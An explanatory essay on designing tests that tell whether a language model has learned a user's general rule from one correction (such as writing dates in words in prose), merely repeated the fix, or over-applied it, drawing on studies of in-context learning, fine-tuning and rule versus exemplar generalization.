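# Measuring Whether a Model Learned a User's Rule or Memorized the Corrected Example

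## What a single correction can and cannot show

Users constantly correct large language models by editing a sentence, retyping an instruction, or telling the model what it got wrong. Each correction concerns one piece of text, but the user often has a more general rule in mind. It is hard to tell from the corrected text alone whether the model has learned that rule or only the particular fix, so finding out requires a test designed for that purpose.

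Suppose a model writes "The meeting is on 03/04/2026" and the user changes the date to "3 April 2026" without comment. The sentence before and after the edit is the corrected example. The intended rule, which the user has not yet stated, is to write the month in words in prose for readers. The rule includes its exceptions, which are to leave data fields and file names alone.

Three things can happen next. The model may repeat the fix, so that this sentence comes out right from now on and every other date stays in digits. It may learn the rule. Or it may over-apply the correction and put "7 September 2026" into a data file, where the program that reads the file expects digits and breaks. The table shows what each outcome looks like on four inputs. (The edit also reveals that this user puts the day first, so 07/09 means 7 September.)

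| Input after the correction | Repeats the fix | Learns the rule | Over-applies the correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same meeting sentence | 3 April 2026 | 3 April 2026 | 3 April 2026 |
| Newsletter: "The library closes on 07/09/2026" | 07/09/2026 | 7 September 2026 | 7 September 2026 |
| Data field: `due_date: 07/09/2026` | unchanged | unchanged | `due_date: 7 September 2026` |
| File name: `minutes_07-09-2026.txt` | unchanged | unchanged | `minutes_7 September 2026.txt` |

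All three columns agree on the meeting sentence. A user who tries that sentence again and sees the right date knows only that the correction had some effect, not which one. The newsletter sentence separates a repeated fix from a learned rule, but not a learned rule from an over-applied one, so a model that corrupts data files would get full marks on a test made only of newsletter sentences.

The newsletter sentence is an in-scope case, a new input to which the intended rule applies. The data field and the file name are look-alike cases, which are new inputs that resemble the corrected example but fall outside the rule. All three are held-out cases, meaning the model did not see them during correction or learning. Stephan, Khazatsky and colleagues (2024) used a similar division in *RLVF*. They found that a model given feedback such as "Don't use emojis when drafting emails to my boss" in its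 prompt also followed it where it was irrelevant. For a user who wants only code in reply to Python coding questions, one in-scope prompt was a request for a queue class in Python, and one look-alike prompt was a question about whether Python or Julia is more popular for language processing. With the methods they compared with their own, the better a model followed feedback in scope, the more its behavior tended to change out of scope. This is a good reason to always report the look-alike score with the in-scope score.

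### Passing on the corrected cases

*More Rules, Longer Lists?* (Qiu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) measures how badly success on corrected cases can mislead. In one task, an AI agent (a model that works in several steps, here by writing and revising programs) must count flight segments but skip those in "review queue B8". Nobody tells the agent that B8 stands for the founding members of Star Alliance, a group of airlines. It gets Lufthansa as an example, and feedback then adds that Thai Airways belongs to the queue and ITA Airways does not. An agent can pass the practice task by recording those names. The test includes members that were never mentioned, such as United Airlines, mixed with similar airlines from outside the group.

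ACE is a method in which the agent keeps and edits a playbook of lessons. With OpenAI's GPT-6-Luna, it passed 95% of the practice levels but solved 8% of the test inputs that contained unseen members. With the stronger GPT-6-Sol, it solved about 60% of those inputs, so the failure depends on the combination of model and method. ReasoningBank, another method in the comparison, made the opposite error with GPT-6-Luna, wrongly removing about half of the non-members.

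Qiu and colleagues concede that an agent might sensibly decline to generalize from two members and one non-member, so repeating a fix isn't always a failure of reasoning. To test whether caution explained the results, they changed the practice task so that a bare list of names failed a second time and feedback revealed one more member. ACE with GPT-6-Luna added that member to its list but still excluded the last unseen member only 9.5% of the time, so caution seems a poor explanation.

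The date correction provides even less evidence, with one positive example and no negative one. The edit doesn't mention file names, and many other rules would produce the same edit, such as one that covers only meetings. A model that arrives at the user's rule relies partly on what it already knew about how people write dates and how programs read them. The test therefore measures whether the model correctly guesses the user's intention, and it cannot measure valid inference because the rule doesn't follow from the edit.

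A single system can also learn one rule and over-apply another. *Answering clinicians' questions over trial evidence tables with verifiable, feedback-driven language models* (Roy Choudhury, Roy Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that did both. The system answers questions about a table of 159 cancer trial records and turns expert corrections into small reusable programs. To tell learned rules from memorized answers, the researchers drew simulated corrections from half of the trials and tested the system on the other half. The share of correct values there rose from 84.1% to 90.5%, which memorized answers could not explain. But in the main experiment, with corrections from all the trials, the system reused a rule from a neighboring topic on 17 questions about one class of drugs. The score on those questions (F1, which penalizes both missing and wrong values) fell from 100%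 to 5.9%. The score over all 1,201 held-out questions still rose from 77.9% to 84.9%, so the average alone would not have revealed the failure.

### Prompt, memory store and weights

A correction must be stored somewhere to affect later output. The simplest place is the prompt, the text the model receives before it answers, including earlier turns of the conversation. In-context learning means that the model adapts to examples or feedback in the prompt without any change to its weights. The weights are the numbers, often billions, that the model learns in training and that determine how it turns input into output.

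A correction that exists only in the prompt is gone when the next conversation starts. *User Misconceptions of LLM-Based Conversational Programming Assistants* (2025) describes users who referred to earlier conversations as if the model could see them. One asked for a reminder of an earlier system message, and the model replied that it retains nothing between interactions.

The second place is a memory store. Software saves a note outside the model and puts it back into the prompt of later sessions. The weights again stay unchanged, so this is still in-context learning, but it can also fail if the software writes down the wrong thing or doesn't retrieve the note when it is needed. The note's wording alone can determine the outcome. In the airline task, one ACE playbook named Lufthansa and Thai Airways as confirmed members and added an instruction to go by the exact airline value, so an agent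 that follows the note can only repeat the fix. In *TellOnce*, Zhou, Guo and colleagues (2026) try to avoid such notes by storing each correction as a rule with its scope, conditions and exceptions.

The last place a correction can be stored is in the model's weights. Fine-tuning changes the weights by training an already trained model further, usually on a much smaller set of examples. Afterwards the model can follow the correction without a reminder in the prompt. In *Automatically Correcting Large Language Models*, Pan, Saxon and colleagues distinguish this training-time correction from post-hoc correction, which repairs an output without changing the model. They also note that fine-tuning the largest closed models may be infeasible.

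How far a correction generalizes depends on whether it is in the prompt or the weights. Lampinen and Chaudhry (2025), in *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, gave models the same information either in context or through fine-tuning and found that in-context learning generalized more flexibly overall, with some exceptions. *Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) used artificial languages with known grammars and found that fine-tuning did better on new examples from the language being taught, while in-context results varied a lot from model to model. These are different tests, and neither settles which method is better for a date format. They do mean that a score for a correction in the prompt is weak evidence about the same correction in the weights.

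### A model can store the example and learn the rule

The test does not sort models into memorizers and rule learners, because a model can do both. *Memorization and Generalization in Generative Models* (2026) collects evidence against the view in older learning theory that memorization is the opposite of generalization. That evidence includes a 2017 result that neural networks can fit randomly labeled data perfectly and still generalize on real data.

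An experiment with sums shows that a model can memorize wrong answers and still use the rule they violate. In *Reason to Rote*, Du, Mondorf and colleagues (2025) trained small models from scratch on 40,000 additions of four-digit numbers, after replacing the answers to 5% of them with wrong ones. By the end of training, the models reproduced the wrong answers almost perfectly and also added new pairs of numbers almost perfectly. On the falsified problems, they had at first given the correct sums, which they had never seen, and only later switched to the wrong ones. Even after the switch, when the researchers decoded the third of the model's four layers on these problems, they found the correct first digit about half the time and the memorized one about a tenth of the time. In the last layer, they found the memorized digit almost every time.

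*The Rules-and-Facts Model for Simultaneous Generalization and Memorization in Neural Networks* (Farné, Boncoraglio and Zdeborová, 2026) treats the same situation mathematically. Its everyday example is the English past tense, where "jumped" follows a rule and "went" has to be memorized. In the model, each training input *x* is a list of *d* random numbers. With probability 1 − ε, its label follows a fixed rule, *y* = sign(*w*·*x*/√*d*), where *w* is a hidden list of weights. With probability ε, the label is an isolated fact, set to +1 or −1 at random. The evaluator, unlike the learner, knows which labels are random, and separately measures the share of them that the trained system fails to reproduce and the chance that it breaks the rule on a new input. A system with enough spare capacity can keep both errors low, but the settings that minimize error on new inputs can make recall of the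 facts worse.

Both studies used many training examples and simple or small systems, so they don't show how often a large assistant will generalize from one edited date. They do show that perfect recall of "The meeting is on 3 April 2026" is no evidence that the model failed to learn the rule, because it may have both stored the sentence and learned the rule. A test can measure how far the changed behavior extends. For example, a tester could report that the model wrote the month in words in 70% of new prose sentences and 15% of data fields (these numbers are invented), without having to classify the model as having learned the rule or memorized the example.

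### What users expect from one correction

Users seem to expect a model to learn from very few examples. The most specific figure comes from a remark by Shankar, a computer scientist at Berkeley, which the software developer Willison (2024) posted online. Shankar recalled that people in user studies expected a model to learn from any interaction with them and to "get it" after one or two demonstrations. *Who Validates the Validators?* (Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues, 2024) reports the research behind the remark. Nine practitioners with experience of language models worked on a task where a model picked out named entities from 100 tweets. They gave its outputs a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, and a tool used these grades to choose automatic checks for the remaining outputs. Four participants wanted the tool to feed their grades and comments into its prompts for new checks. Some were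 confused when their grades seemed to make little difference.

This is thin evidence about users in general. The participants were nine experienced developers shaping automatic checks, which is quite different from editing a sentence, and "one or two" is a researcher's summary of what people wanted rather than a measurement. A user's intended rule can also change while the user is still correcting, which complicates building a test. Two participants in the study began by rejecting every output that contained an entity other than a proper noun, but after seeing more outputs they decided it was enough for *most* entities to be proper nouns.

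Other studies also suggest that users correct models briefly and expect a lot from those corrections. In *Feedback by Design* (2026), participants' feedback tended to be short-lived and to concern only the latest turn, so a model may get only one quick remark. *RecalibrateGPT* (2026) surveyed 12 heavy users about the corrections they retype most, and one complained, "I kept retyping the same constraints". In *From Momentary Emotion Inference to Sustained Emotion Support* (2026), 19 people tried a companion agent and judged whether it had taken in a correction by its later responses. Nine of them described corrections that did not last, or gave up correcting. The complaint has some basis, since Zhou and colleagues found that coding agents with a standard memory system still violated 57.5% of the applicable preference checks.

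### The steps of a test

The tester first writes down the intended rule with its exceptions, along with rival rules that would explain the same edit. The tester then prepares held-out cases, including some where the rule applies and some that look similar but fall outside it. Some are close to the corrected example and others are far from it. The model answers all of them once without the correction. The tester then gives the correction once, in one chosen place, and runs the same cases again, adding versions that differ in one detail. Finally, the tester compares how often the model now writes the month in words where the user wants that with how often it does so where the user doesn't.

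## Writing down the intended rule and the rules it could be confused with

The intended rule for dates leaves gaps, even with its exceptions for data fields and file names. A newsletter may quote an old notice with its date in digits, or contain a table with a narrow date column, and the user may never have thought about either case. The tester can ask the user about such cases. If that is impossible, it is better to leave them out of the test, because nobody could say which answer is wrong.

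The harder job is to find the rival rules, which fit the corrected example equally well but give different answers elsewhere.

### One example fits many rules

Rival rules come from the features of the corrected example. The meeting sentence is prose, concerns a meeting, is very short, has a date in 2026, and has a day and month that a reader could confuse (03/04 is 3 April to some people and March 4 to others). The user may have cared about any of these features or none. Even if the tester considers only rules of the form "write the month in words when these features are present", a rule can require or ignore each feature, so 2<sup>*k*</sup> rules fit an example with *k* features. These five features already give 32.

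Further corrections reduce the number of rules that fit, but never to one. The philosopher Nelson Goodman showed this with an invented word, "grue". An object is grue if someone examines it before some time *t* and it is green, or if nobody does and it is blue. Until *t*, every emerald that anyone has examined is both green and grue, so the evidence supports "all emeralds are grue" just as well as "all emeralds are green". Yet the two claims conflict for every emerald that nobody examines before *t*. For dates, a similar rule is "write the month in words until *t*, and in digits from then on". Every correction the user makes before *t* fits both this rule and the intended one.

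Goodman argued that "grue" looks contrived, with a time built into its definition, only to people who start from "green" and "blue". Someone who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" (the same definition with the colors swapped) would have to define "green" as "grue if examined before *t*, and otherwise bleen", so to that person "green" would be the contrived word. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nelson Goodman* entry explains that the two languages are symmetrical, so no test of grammar or meaning can pick out the words that are safe to generalize from. Goodman's solution was to appeal to habit. People prefer "green" because they have used it in many more past generalizations, a property he called entrenchment.

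Entrenchment eliminates the rule with the hidden deadline, but it helps less with the rivals that matter in practice, because "prose" and "meeting" are both ordinary words. Goodman held that when two supported hypotheses conflict and neither uses better entrenched words, neither is fit to project onto new cases. So a tester can't list every rival rule and doesn't need to. The list should contain the rules a sensible user might have meant and those a model could easily learn, such as changing every date.

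### Why narrow rules gain from repeated examples

Logic can't choose between rules that fit the evidence equally well, but probability can favor some of them. The cognitive scientist Joshua Tenenbaum, in *Rules and Similarity in Concept Learning*, worked out by how much. Suppose that someone draws examples at random from the cases that a rule covers. If rule *h* covers |*h*| cases, the probability of drawing a particular series *X* of *n* examples is

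*p*(*X* | *h*) = 1/|*h*|<sup>*n*</sup> if the rule covers all of them, and 0 otherwise.

Tenenbaum calls this the size principle. Narrow rules give the same examples a higher probability than broad rules do, and this advantage grows exponentially with the number of examples.

Suppose a user writes 100 dates in prose every month, 10 of them about meetings. A particular meeting sentence has a probability of 1/10 under the rule "meeting dates in prose" and 1/100 under "all dates in prose", so one correction favors the meeting rule by 10 to 1. If the user makes three corrections, all about meetings, the ratio rises to 1,000 to 1. One correction about an invoice would eliminate the meeting rule.

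A learner must then multiply these ratios by each rule's initial plausibility. This step is crucial for a correction because "this sentence only" covers a single case and so gives the corrected example a probability of 1. A learner that considered only how many cases each rule covers would always choose that rule. Tenenbaum compared such a learner with eight people who saw one or more numbers from an unknown set and rated how likely other numbers were to belong to it. The learner that always chose the narrowest rule accounted for 47% of the variation in their ratings, while one that averaged over all the rules, weighted by their probability, accounted for 91%.

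After seeing only the number 16, people gave most other numbers fairly similar ratings, with slightly higher ones for numbers like 8 or 17 that resembled it. After seeing 16, 8, 2 and 64, they accepted the powers of two and rejected nearly everything else, even though "even numbers" and "all powers of two, except 32 or 4" also fitted the examples. In a second experiment with invented words, people settled on a narrow meaning after three examples but not after one. Users who expect a model to learn a rule from one or two corrections may be expecting more than people managed in these experiments.

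The calculation also depends on how the examples came about. Users correct whatever the model happens to get wrong, so if the model writes mostly about meetings, three meeting corrections are expected and give little reason to prefer the meeting rule. People take some account of this. *Sampling Assumptions and the Size Principle in Property Induction* (Fernbach, 2006) found that people followed the size principle more often, though still not consistently, when the task made clear that the examples came from the category itself.

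Language models may not apply the principle on their own. Padmanabhan, Misra and colleagues (2025), in *On Language Models' Sensitivity to Suspicious Coincidences*, gave the number task to five models, including GPT-4o, and added a version about cities. When the prompt contained only the question, the models showed little sign of the effect. Llama-3-8B accepted 85% of the numbers, while people accepted 24%. When the prompt also listed the mathematical properties of each number, GPT-4o's answers closely matched people's. In separate questions, GPT-4o identified nearly all of those properties without the list.

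These models are old now, and newer ones may do better with the plain question. The experiment still matters for designing a correction test because it shows that listing relevant features in the prompt can change how a model generalizes. The tester should therefore keep the list of rival rules out of the model's context.

### Five rules for one edited date

The table below shows how a model would write the month in five cases if it followed each of five rules that fit the edit from "03/04/2026" to "3 April 2026". The invoice, the second meeting and the delivery appear in ordinary sentences.

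| Rule | The same sentence | Invoice due 25/12/2026 | Meeting on 07/08/2026 | Data field `due_date: 07/09/2026` | Delivery on 05/06/2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| This sentence only | words | digits | digits | digits | digits |
| All dates in prose (intended) | words | words | words | digits | words |
| Only prose dates whose day and month could be confused | words | digits | words | digits | words |
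| Every date everywhere | words | words | words | words | words |
| Only meeting dates in prose | words | digits | words | digits | digits |

No two rows are the same, so the answers of a model that consistently follows one of these rules will show which one. A tester doing a quick check would probably try the second meeting first, but four of the five rules pass it.

All four held-out cases are necessary. The invoice is dated 25/12, which nobody can misread because there is no month 25, and it is the only case that separates the intended rule from the rule about confusable dates. The data field is the only case that separates the intended rule from "every date everywhere". Without the delivery, the tester couldn't tell the rule about confusable dates from the rule about meetings. Without the second meeting, a model that had learned the meeting rule would look like one that had only repeated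 the fix.

Four cases with two possible answers each allow 16 patterns, and the five rules account for only five of them. If a model writes the invoice date in words but leaves the second meeting in digits, it isn't following any rule in the table. It may be following a rule the tester didn't think of, or answering inconsistently. A model that follows the intended rule but misses the invoice once will give the same answers as the row for confusable dates, so each column needs several sentences of the same type.

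The corrected example determines which rival rules the tester has to consider. If the user had corrected the invoice sentence instead, the edit would not have fitted the meeting rule or the rule about confusable dates, but it would have fitted others, such as a rule about payments.

### When a test is fair

An unexplained edit doesn't indicate that data fields are exempt, so to interpret the score, the evaluator has to record what information the model had. The record should include the edit, any accompanying comment, any earlier instructions, and any data fields the user had seen and left unchanged.

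Suppose the user adds the comment "Always write the month in words". This eliminates the rules about one sentence, about meetings and about confusable dates. But a model that then changes the data field has followed the comment literally, so it would be odd to mark it down for failing to learn. If the user instead writes "Use words in text for readers and leave data fields alone", only the intended rule remains. The model then has nothing to infer, so the test measures whether it follows an instruction. Averaging these scores with scores from edits without comments would make little sense.

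HERO'S JOURNEY, a benchmark by Zheng, Misra and colleagues (2026), is designed to be fair. The model plays a text adventure in which it must defeat a guardian. Every guardian has a class, such as ranger, and a role, such as prophet. Together, under a hidden rule, these determine which weapon the model must buy or, in four of the eight tasks, which extra steps it must take. The model reads accounts of earlier fights, mixed with four that follow no pattern, and then faces a guardian with a new combination of class and role.

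The researchers choose accounts that meet an identifiability condition, meaning they contain enough information to recover the hidden rule. In one task, the class determines the size of the weapon and the role determines its color. Suppose the model has read only that a ranger prophet required a large red weapon and a captain chirurgeon a short purple one. Being a ranger might explain the size, the color or neither. The accounts must therefore include guardians that share one attribute and differ in the other, such as two rangers with different roles. More exactly, if one draws a dot for each class and each role, and a line for each combination in the accounts, the lines must connect all the dots into a single network.

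Another task, like the date rule, has an exception. The class determines the weapon, except that a chirurgeon of any class requires a "great" weapon. The accounts must show every class in at least one ordinary role and chirurgeons of at least two classes. If the only chirurgeon were a ranger, the accounts wouldn't show whether the great weapon belonged to chirurgeons or to rangers. The test then uses a class that never appears as a chirurgeon in the accounts, once in that role and once in an ordinary one.

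By the same standard, a fair test of whether a model can infer the data-field exception would include at least two data fields, on different subjects, that the user has left in digits. Even that wouldn't exclude a "grue"-type rule, because an identifiability condition can only exclude the kinds of rival rule that its designer thought of.

Zheng and colleagues multiply a model's success rate by its efficiency on the tasks it solves. Efficiency is (*N*/*t* − 1)/(*N* − 1), where *N* is the number of tries an exhaustive search might need and *t* is the number the model took. With five possible weapons, success on the first try scores 1, on the second 0.375 and on the fifth 0. The researchers tested six models and, on a smaller set of tasks, seven people. People averaged 0.64, and the strongest model, GPT-OSS-120B, averaged 0.51. The gap came entirely from the tasks with extra steps, where people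 scored 0.60 and the model 0.30. On the weapon tasks, the model scored slightly higher than people (0.71 to 0.68). The model was much worse at stating the rule, scoring 0.41 out of 1 to people's 0.71. These differences are rough because only seven people were tested.

A good score doesn't prove that the model used the rule, so the researchers varied how much information it had about the rule. They gave two models none, a third, two thirds, all or double the accounts needed to identify it. On most tasks, scores rose as the set of accounts became more complete. On four of the eight tasks, scores then levelled off, which suggests that the models had lacked information about the rule and that adding examples did little in itself.

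On one weapon task, by contrast, the models scored best on an incomplete set, apparently because they were copying. If the accounts mention *m* different weapons, including the right one, a model that picks one of them at random has a 1/*m* chance of being right, and *m* is small when there are few accounts. The models' scores followed these odds more closely than they followed the amount of information about the rule.

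If a date test uses new dates, a model can't pass by copying "3 April 2026", because that date is wrong in every held-out sentence. The model can still pass by copying the format everywhere if the test has no look-alike cases where that format is wrong.

### Separating a rule from resemblance

A model could produce the intended row of the date table without using a rule. Sentences about invoices and deliveries resemble the corrected sentence more than a data field does, so a model that treats similar inputs alike might get every column right. Dasgupta, Grant and Griffiths (2022) devised a test for this in *Distinguishing rule- and exemplar-based generalization in learning systems*. They call a learner rule-based if it decides by the fewest features that separate the categories, and exemplar-based if it decides by overall resemblance to the examples it has seen.

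They explain the test with colored shapes. Green objects have the made-up name "dax" and purple ones the name "fep", and shape is irrelevant. The learner sees a few named objects and then has to name a green circle. The training examples differ between three conditions:

- **Cue conflict.** The learner sees a green diamond called "dax" and a purple circle called "fep". Color and shape predict the names equally well, so the answer shows only which feature the learner prefers. The researchers expect people to say "fep", because people tend to name objects by their shape.
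- **Zero-shot.** The learner sees a green diamond called "dax" and a purple diamond called "fep", but no circle. A rule-based learner goes by color and answers "dax". An exemplar-based learner gives the same answer, because the green circle shares its color with the dax and shares nothing with the fep.
- **Partial exposure.** The learner sees both diamonds and also a purple circle called "fep". For a rule-based learner nothing changes, since color still separates all the examples. But the green circle now shares its color with a dax and its shape with a fep, so an exemplar-based learner has no reason to prefer either name.

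Success in the zero-shot condition is what testers usually take as a sign of generalization, and here both types of learner succeed. Only the comparison with partial exposure tells them apart. If *A* is the share of correct answers on the held-out combination in each condition, the two measures are

feature-level bias = *A*(cue conflict) − 0.5

exemplar-versus-rule propensity = *A*(zero-shot) − *A*(partial exposure).

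A feature-level bias of 0.5 means the learner always uses the feature that determines the name, and −0.5 means it always uses the irrelevant one. A propensity of 0 indicates a rule-based learner, and higher values indicate that the learner relies more on resemblance.

Dasgupta and colleagues applied this to a small neural network that learned to separate positive from negative movie reviews. The presence of the word "film" corresponded to shape. In the cue-conflict condition, the network classified 19.7% of the held-out reviews correctly, a bias of about −0.3, so it learned "film" more easily than sentiment. Accuracy was 84% in the zero-shot condition, which would look like a success on its own, but only 30.1% with partial exposure, a propensity of 0.54. The added reviews made the network much less accurate, even though the rule it had learned without them would have classified them correctly.

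Partial exposure makes the irrelevant feature correlate with the name (the correlation is 0.58), but that correlation alone can't explain the drop in accuracy. The researchers tested other mixtures of training examples that had the same correlation. In a simple task with points on a plane, accuracy was much closer to the zero-shot level, and with photographs of faces the drop disappeared.

A more serious problem is that the formula can class a learner that follows a rule as exemplar-based. "A dax is a green diamond" fits every example in the partial exposure condition, but a learner with that rule would call the green circle a fep, so the formula would class the learner as exemplar-based. The formula therefore measures a preference for rules with few features. For dates, the counterpart of "green diamond" is the rule about meeting dates in prose, so a high propensity doesn't show whether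 a model follows this rival rule or goes by resemblance.

### The partial exposure test with dates

In the date correction, where the date appears (prose or a data field) can stand in for color, and what the date is for (a meeting or an invoice) can stand in for shape. The user corrects the meeting sentence once. The model also sees two data fields where the user has left the dates in digits. In every condition, the test case is an invoice date in prose, which the model should write in words.

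| Condition | Date that the user changes to words | Data fields that the user leaves in digits |
|---|---|---|
| Cue conflict | Meeting, in prose | Two invoice dates |
| Zero-shot | Meeting, in prose | Two meeting dates |
| Partial exposure | Meeting, in prose | One meeting date and one invoice date |

Suppose the model writes the month in words in 90% of invoice sentences in the zero-shot condition and in 55% with partial exposure. The propensity is then 0.90 − 0.55 = 0.35. Seeing one invoice date in a data field has made the model less likely to change invoice dates in prose, which would not happen if it followed the intended rule.

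The number of data fields has to stay the same across conditions, because a model that sees more unchanged dates may become less likely to change any. Dasgupta and colleagues also kept the number of examples constant, and they gave the two categories equal weight so that guessing would be right half the time. Here, 0.5 is not a sensible reference point for feature-level bias, because the model sees one correction and two untouched fields, and it already tends to write dates in certain ways. The tester can instead subtract the uncorrected baseline, which is how often the same model writes the month in words in these sentences when it sees the data fields but no correction.

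## Held-out cases at increasing distance from the corrected example

Suppose the model now fixes the meeting sentence but leaves an invoice date in digits. The invoice sentence differs from the corrected one in its date, wording and topic, so the tester can't tell which difference caused the failure. It is better to use a series of test cases, each sharing one fewer feature with the corrected example. Transfer distance is how much a test case differs from the corrected example, measured by the features they still share.

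| Step | Test case | Feature dropped at this step |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | "The meeting is on 03/04/2026" | none |
| 1 | "The meeting is on 07/08/2026" | the date |
| 2 | "We will meet again on 07/08/2026 to agree the budget" | the wording |
| 3 | "Your invoice is due on 07/08/2026" | the topic |
| 4 | A newsletter of several paragraphs, one of which announces that the library reopens on 07/08/2026 | the short text |
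| 5 | The same kind of newsletter, with the date 25/11/2026 | the ambiguity of day and month |

Every case in the table is prose for readers, since a date anywhere else would be a look-alike.

If the model writes the month in words in 95% of cases up to step 2 but in only 30% from step 3 on (invented numbers), it has probably learned the rule about meetings. A drop at step 4 would be harder to interpret, because those cases differ from the corrected example in both topic and length. Testing the model on a long email about a meeting would show whether length alone caused the drop.

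The tester also needs the model's baseline score without the correction at every step. Newsletter writers usually spell out the month, so the model may do the same without any correction. A high score at step 4 would then be weak evidence that the correction had an effect.

### A ladder of programming problems

Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *The Generalization Spectrum*, built a ladder of this kind from programming problems. They taught Qwen3-4B-Thinking, a small model with about four billion weights, using 64 seed problems from the contest site Codeforces. Each seed problem corresponds to the corrected example, and was one the model found hard but could solve at least once in eight attempts. Scoring is simple because a program either passes all of a problem's tests or fails.

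| Level | Test problem | What it no longer shares with the seed problem |
|---|---|---|
| D0 | The seed problem, in Python | nothing |
| D1 | The same problem, in C++ | the form of the code |
| D2 | The same task with a new story | the story |
| D3 | Another problem from the same family of algorithms | the task, its solution and its tests |
| D4 | A random problem from the same source and period | the family |

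One seed problem is about a girl in a video-game maze two cells high, where cells turn to lava and back. After each change, the program must report whether she can reach the exit. In the D2 version, a maintenance trolley travels along two parallel railway lines whose segments close and reopen. The inputs and correct outputs are the same as in the seed problem. In the D3 problem, the program must find the fewest buses needed to travel between two cities, which also involves finding routes but needs a different solution.

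The D2 problems were the hardest to make. GPT-5.2 wrote the new stories, and Gemini-3-Pro checked that the task was still the same. Gemini-3-Pro then solved each new problem without seeing the original, and its program had to pass the original problem's tests.

Zhang and colleagues also measured how similar the problem texts were to the seeds, on a scale where identical texts score 1. The average was 0.51 at D2, 0.37 at D3 and 0.35 at D4. D3 and D4 score almost the same, although only D3 shares the seed's type of algorithm. A text-similarity score therefore can't replace a list of the features each case shares with the corrected example.

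### Measuring the gain at each distance

Let *r*<sub>*i*</sub>(*M*) be the share of attempts that the original model *M* gets right at level *i*, and *r*<sub>*i*</sub>(*M*<sub>*S*</sub>) the same share after it has learned from the seed set *S*. Zhang and colleagues define

gain(*i*) = *r*<sub>*i*</sub>(*M*<sub>*S*</sub>) − *r*<sub>*i*</sub>(*M*)

normalized gain(*i*) = gain(*i*) / (1 − *r*<sub>*i*</sub>(*M*)).

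Normalized gain is the share of the possible improvement that the model achieved. If a correction raises the application rate from 10% to 55% in invoices and from 60% to 80% in newsletters, the gains are 45 and 20 points. The largest possible gains were 90 and 40 points, so the normalized gain is 0.5 in both cases.

The near-far gap is the average normalized gain at D1 and D2 minus the average at D3 and D4. A large gap means the model improved more on problems close to the seed problems than on distant ones. A small gap is not necessarily good, since a method that taught the model nothing would have a gap of zero.

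The methods also learn the seed problems at different speeds. Supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model to reproduce a reference solution with its reasoning, took 900 training steps to reach 61% on them. Reinforcement learning, in which the model writes its own solutions and receives a reward when one passes every test, reached 60% after 170 steps. If Zhang and colleagues had compared the models at the end of training, a method could have looked better at transfer only because it had learned more of the seed problems.

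They therefore saved the model at intervals during training and compared versions with about the same D0 score, which they call a matched-memorization comparison. The table gives the share of correct attempts when that score is about 0.6. In-context learning has no training to stop early, so its D0 score is what the model achieved with one solved seed problem in the prompt.

| Method | Seed problem (D0) | In C++ (D1) | New story (D2) | Same family (D3) | Random problem (D4) |
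|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.26 | 0.24 | 0.29 | 0.24 | 0.22 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 0.61 | 0.41 | 0.31 | 0.19 | 0.22 |
| Reinforcement learning | 0.60 | 0.54 | 0.38 | 0.33 | 0.35 |
| In-context, matching example | 0.65 | 0.57 | 0.63 | 0.17 | 0.10 |
| In-context, random example | 0.21 | 0.17 | 0.21 | unclear | 0.10 |

The two trained models look equally good on the seed problems. When the problems have a new story, supervised fine-tuning loses almost all of its gain, while reinforcement learning keeps some. The near-far gap is 16.3 points for supervised fine-tuning and 11.7 for reinforcement learning.

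The errors help explain the difference. In C++, 17.6% of the programs the model wrote after supervised fine-tuning failed to compile, against 5.5% after reinforcement learning, so some of the loss at D1 came from faulty C++ and needn't mean that the model had forgotten the solution. At D2, Zhang and colleagues had GPT-5.2 sort the failures by cause. The original model chose the wrong type of algorithm 177 times, compared with 125 after reinforcement learning and 172 after supervised fine-tuning. Yet supervised fine-tuning had nearly halved such errors on the seeds, apparently because the fine-tuned model had learned to recognize those problems by their wording.

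With in-context learning, where the prompt contains the matching solution, the model does as well on a new story as on the original problem. But at D3 and D4 it does worse than with no example, and the near-far gap is 57.9 points.

The random example controls for the possibility that any solved problem in the prompt helps by showing what a good solution looks like. The model did worse with a random example than without one, so the gain at D0 to D2 came from the match between example and problem. The D3 result is unclear because Zhang and colleagues report both a score of 0.06 and a drop of 0.06 from 0.24, which can't both be right. A date test can include the same control by putting an unrelated correction in the prompt, such as one about spelling.

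In the main experiment, the researchers supplied the matching example. When a text-similarity search chose from the 64 seeds instead, it found the right one for only 47.5% of the D2 problems, and the D2 score fell from 0.63 to 0.44. A language model that read all 64 problem statements chose correctly every time.

The researchers also tried telling the model how the example related to the new problem. At D2, a note saying that only the description had changed raised the score from 64% to 72%, and adding pseudocode (a plain outline of the algorithm) raised it to 80%. Neither helped much at D3. A user's comment could have a similar effect in a correction test, which is another reason to score commented and uncommented edits separately.

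### What the coding results can show

The experiment shows that two models can perform equally well on the examples they learned from but very differently on cases close to those examples. It is much weaker evidence that reinforcement learning generalizes better than supervised fine-tuning.

Reinforcement learning's advantage depends partly on when the methods are compared. At a D0 score of about 0.4, supervised fine-tuning was ahead in C++, by 0.41 to 0.34. Reinforcement learning's lead at D3 and D4 is also uncertain, because each level has only 64 problems and the main results have no confidence intervals. When Zhang and colleagues repeated the experiment with 256 seeds, and again with an eight-billion-parameter model from another family, reinforcement learning stayed ahead near the seeds, but the methods converged at D3 and D4.

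Equal scores at D0 may not mean equal memorization. Reinforcement learning improved the model even on random problems, so some of its gain on the seeds probably came from better general programming ability. The model trained with supervised fine-tuning may have had to memorize more to reach the same score.

The choice of training solutions matters too. Zhang and colleagues also ran supervised fine-tuning on correct solutions that the model had written itself. At the same D0 score, the resulting model scored 0.29 at D3 and 0.31 at D4, not far below reinforcement learning. *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"* (Hou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) suggests that the amount of data matters as well. In that study, models were trained on mathematics and tested on other kinds of reasoning. Reinforcement learning used eight attempts per problem, while supervised fine-tuning used only one solution.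 When supervised fine-tuning also used eight attempts, including wrong ones, it generalized about as well as reinforcement learning. Supervised fine-tuning in the coding experiment also used only one reference solution per problem.

The four-billion-weight model had to learn to solve problems it usually failed, whereas any current assistant can already write "3 April 2026" and only has to learn from the user's correction when to use that format. The coding levels contain no cases where the seed's solution is tempting but wrong, so they don't measure over-application. Their scores don't predict how widely a large assistant will apply a date correction, but the same method can be used to measure this. A tester who compares a correction in the prompt with one in the weights should first check that the assistant gets the meeting sentence right equally often with both.

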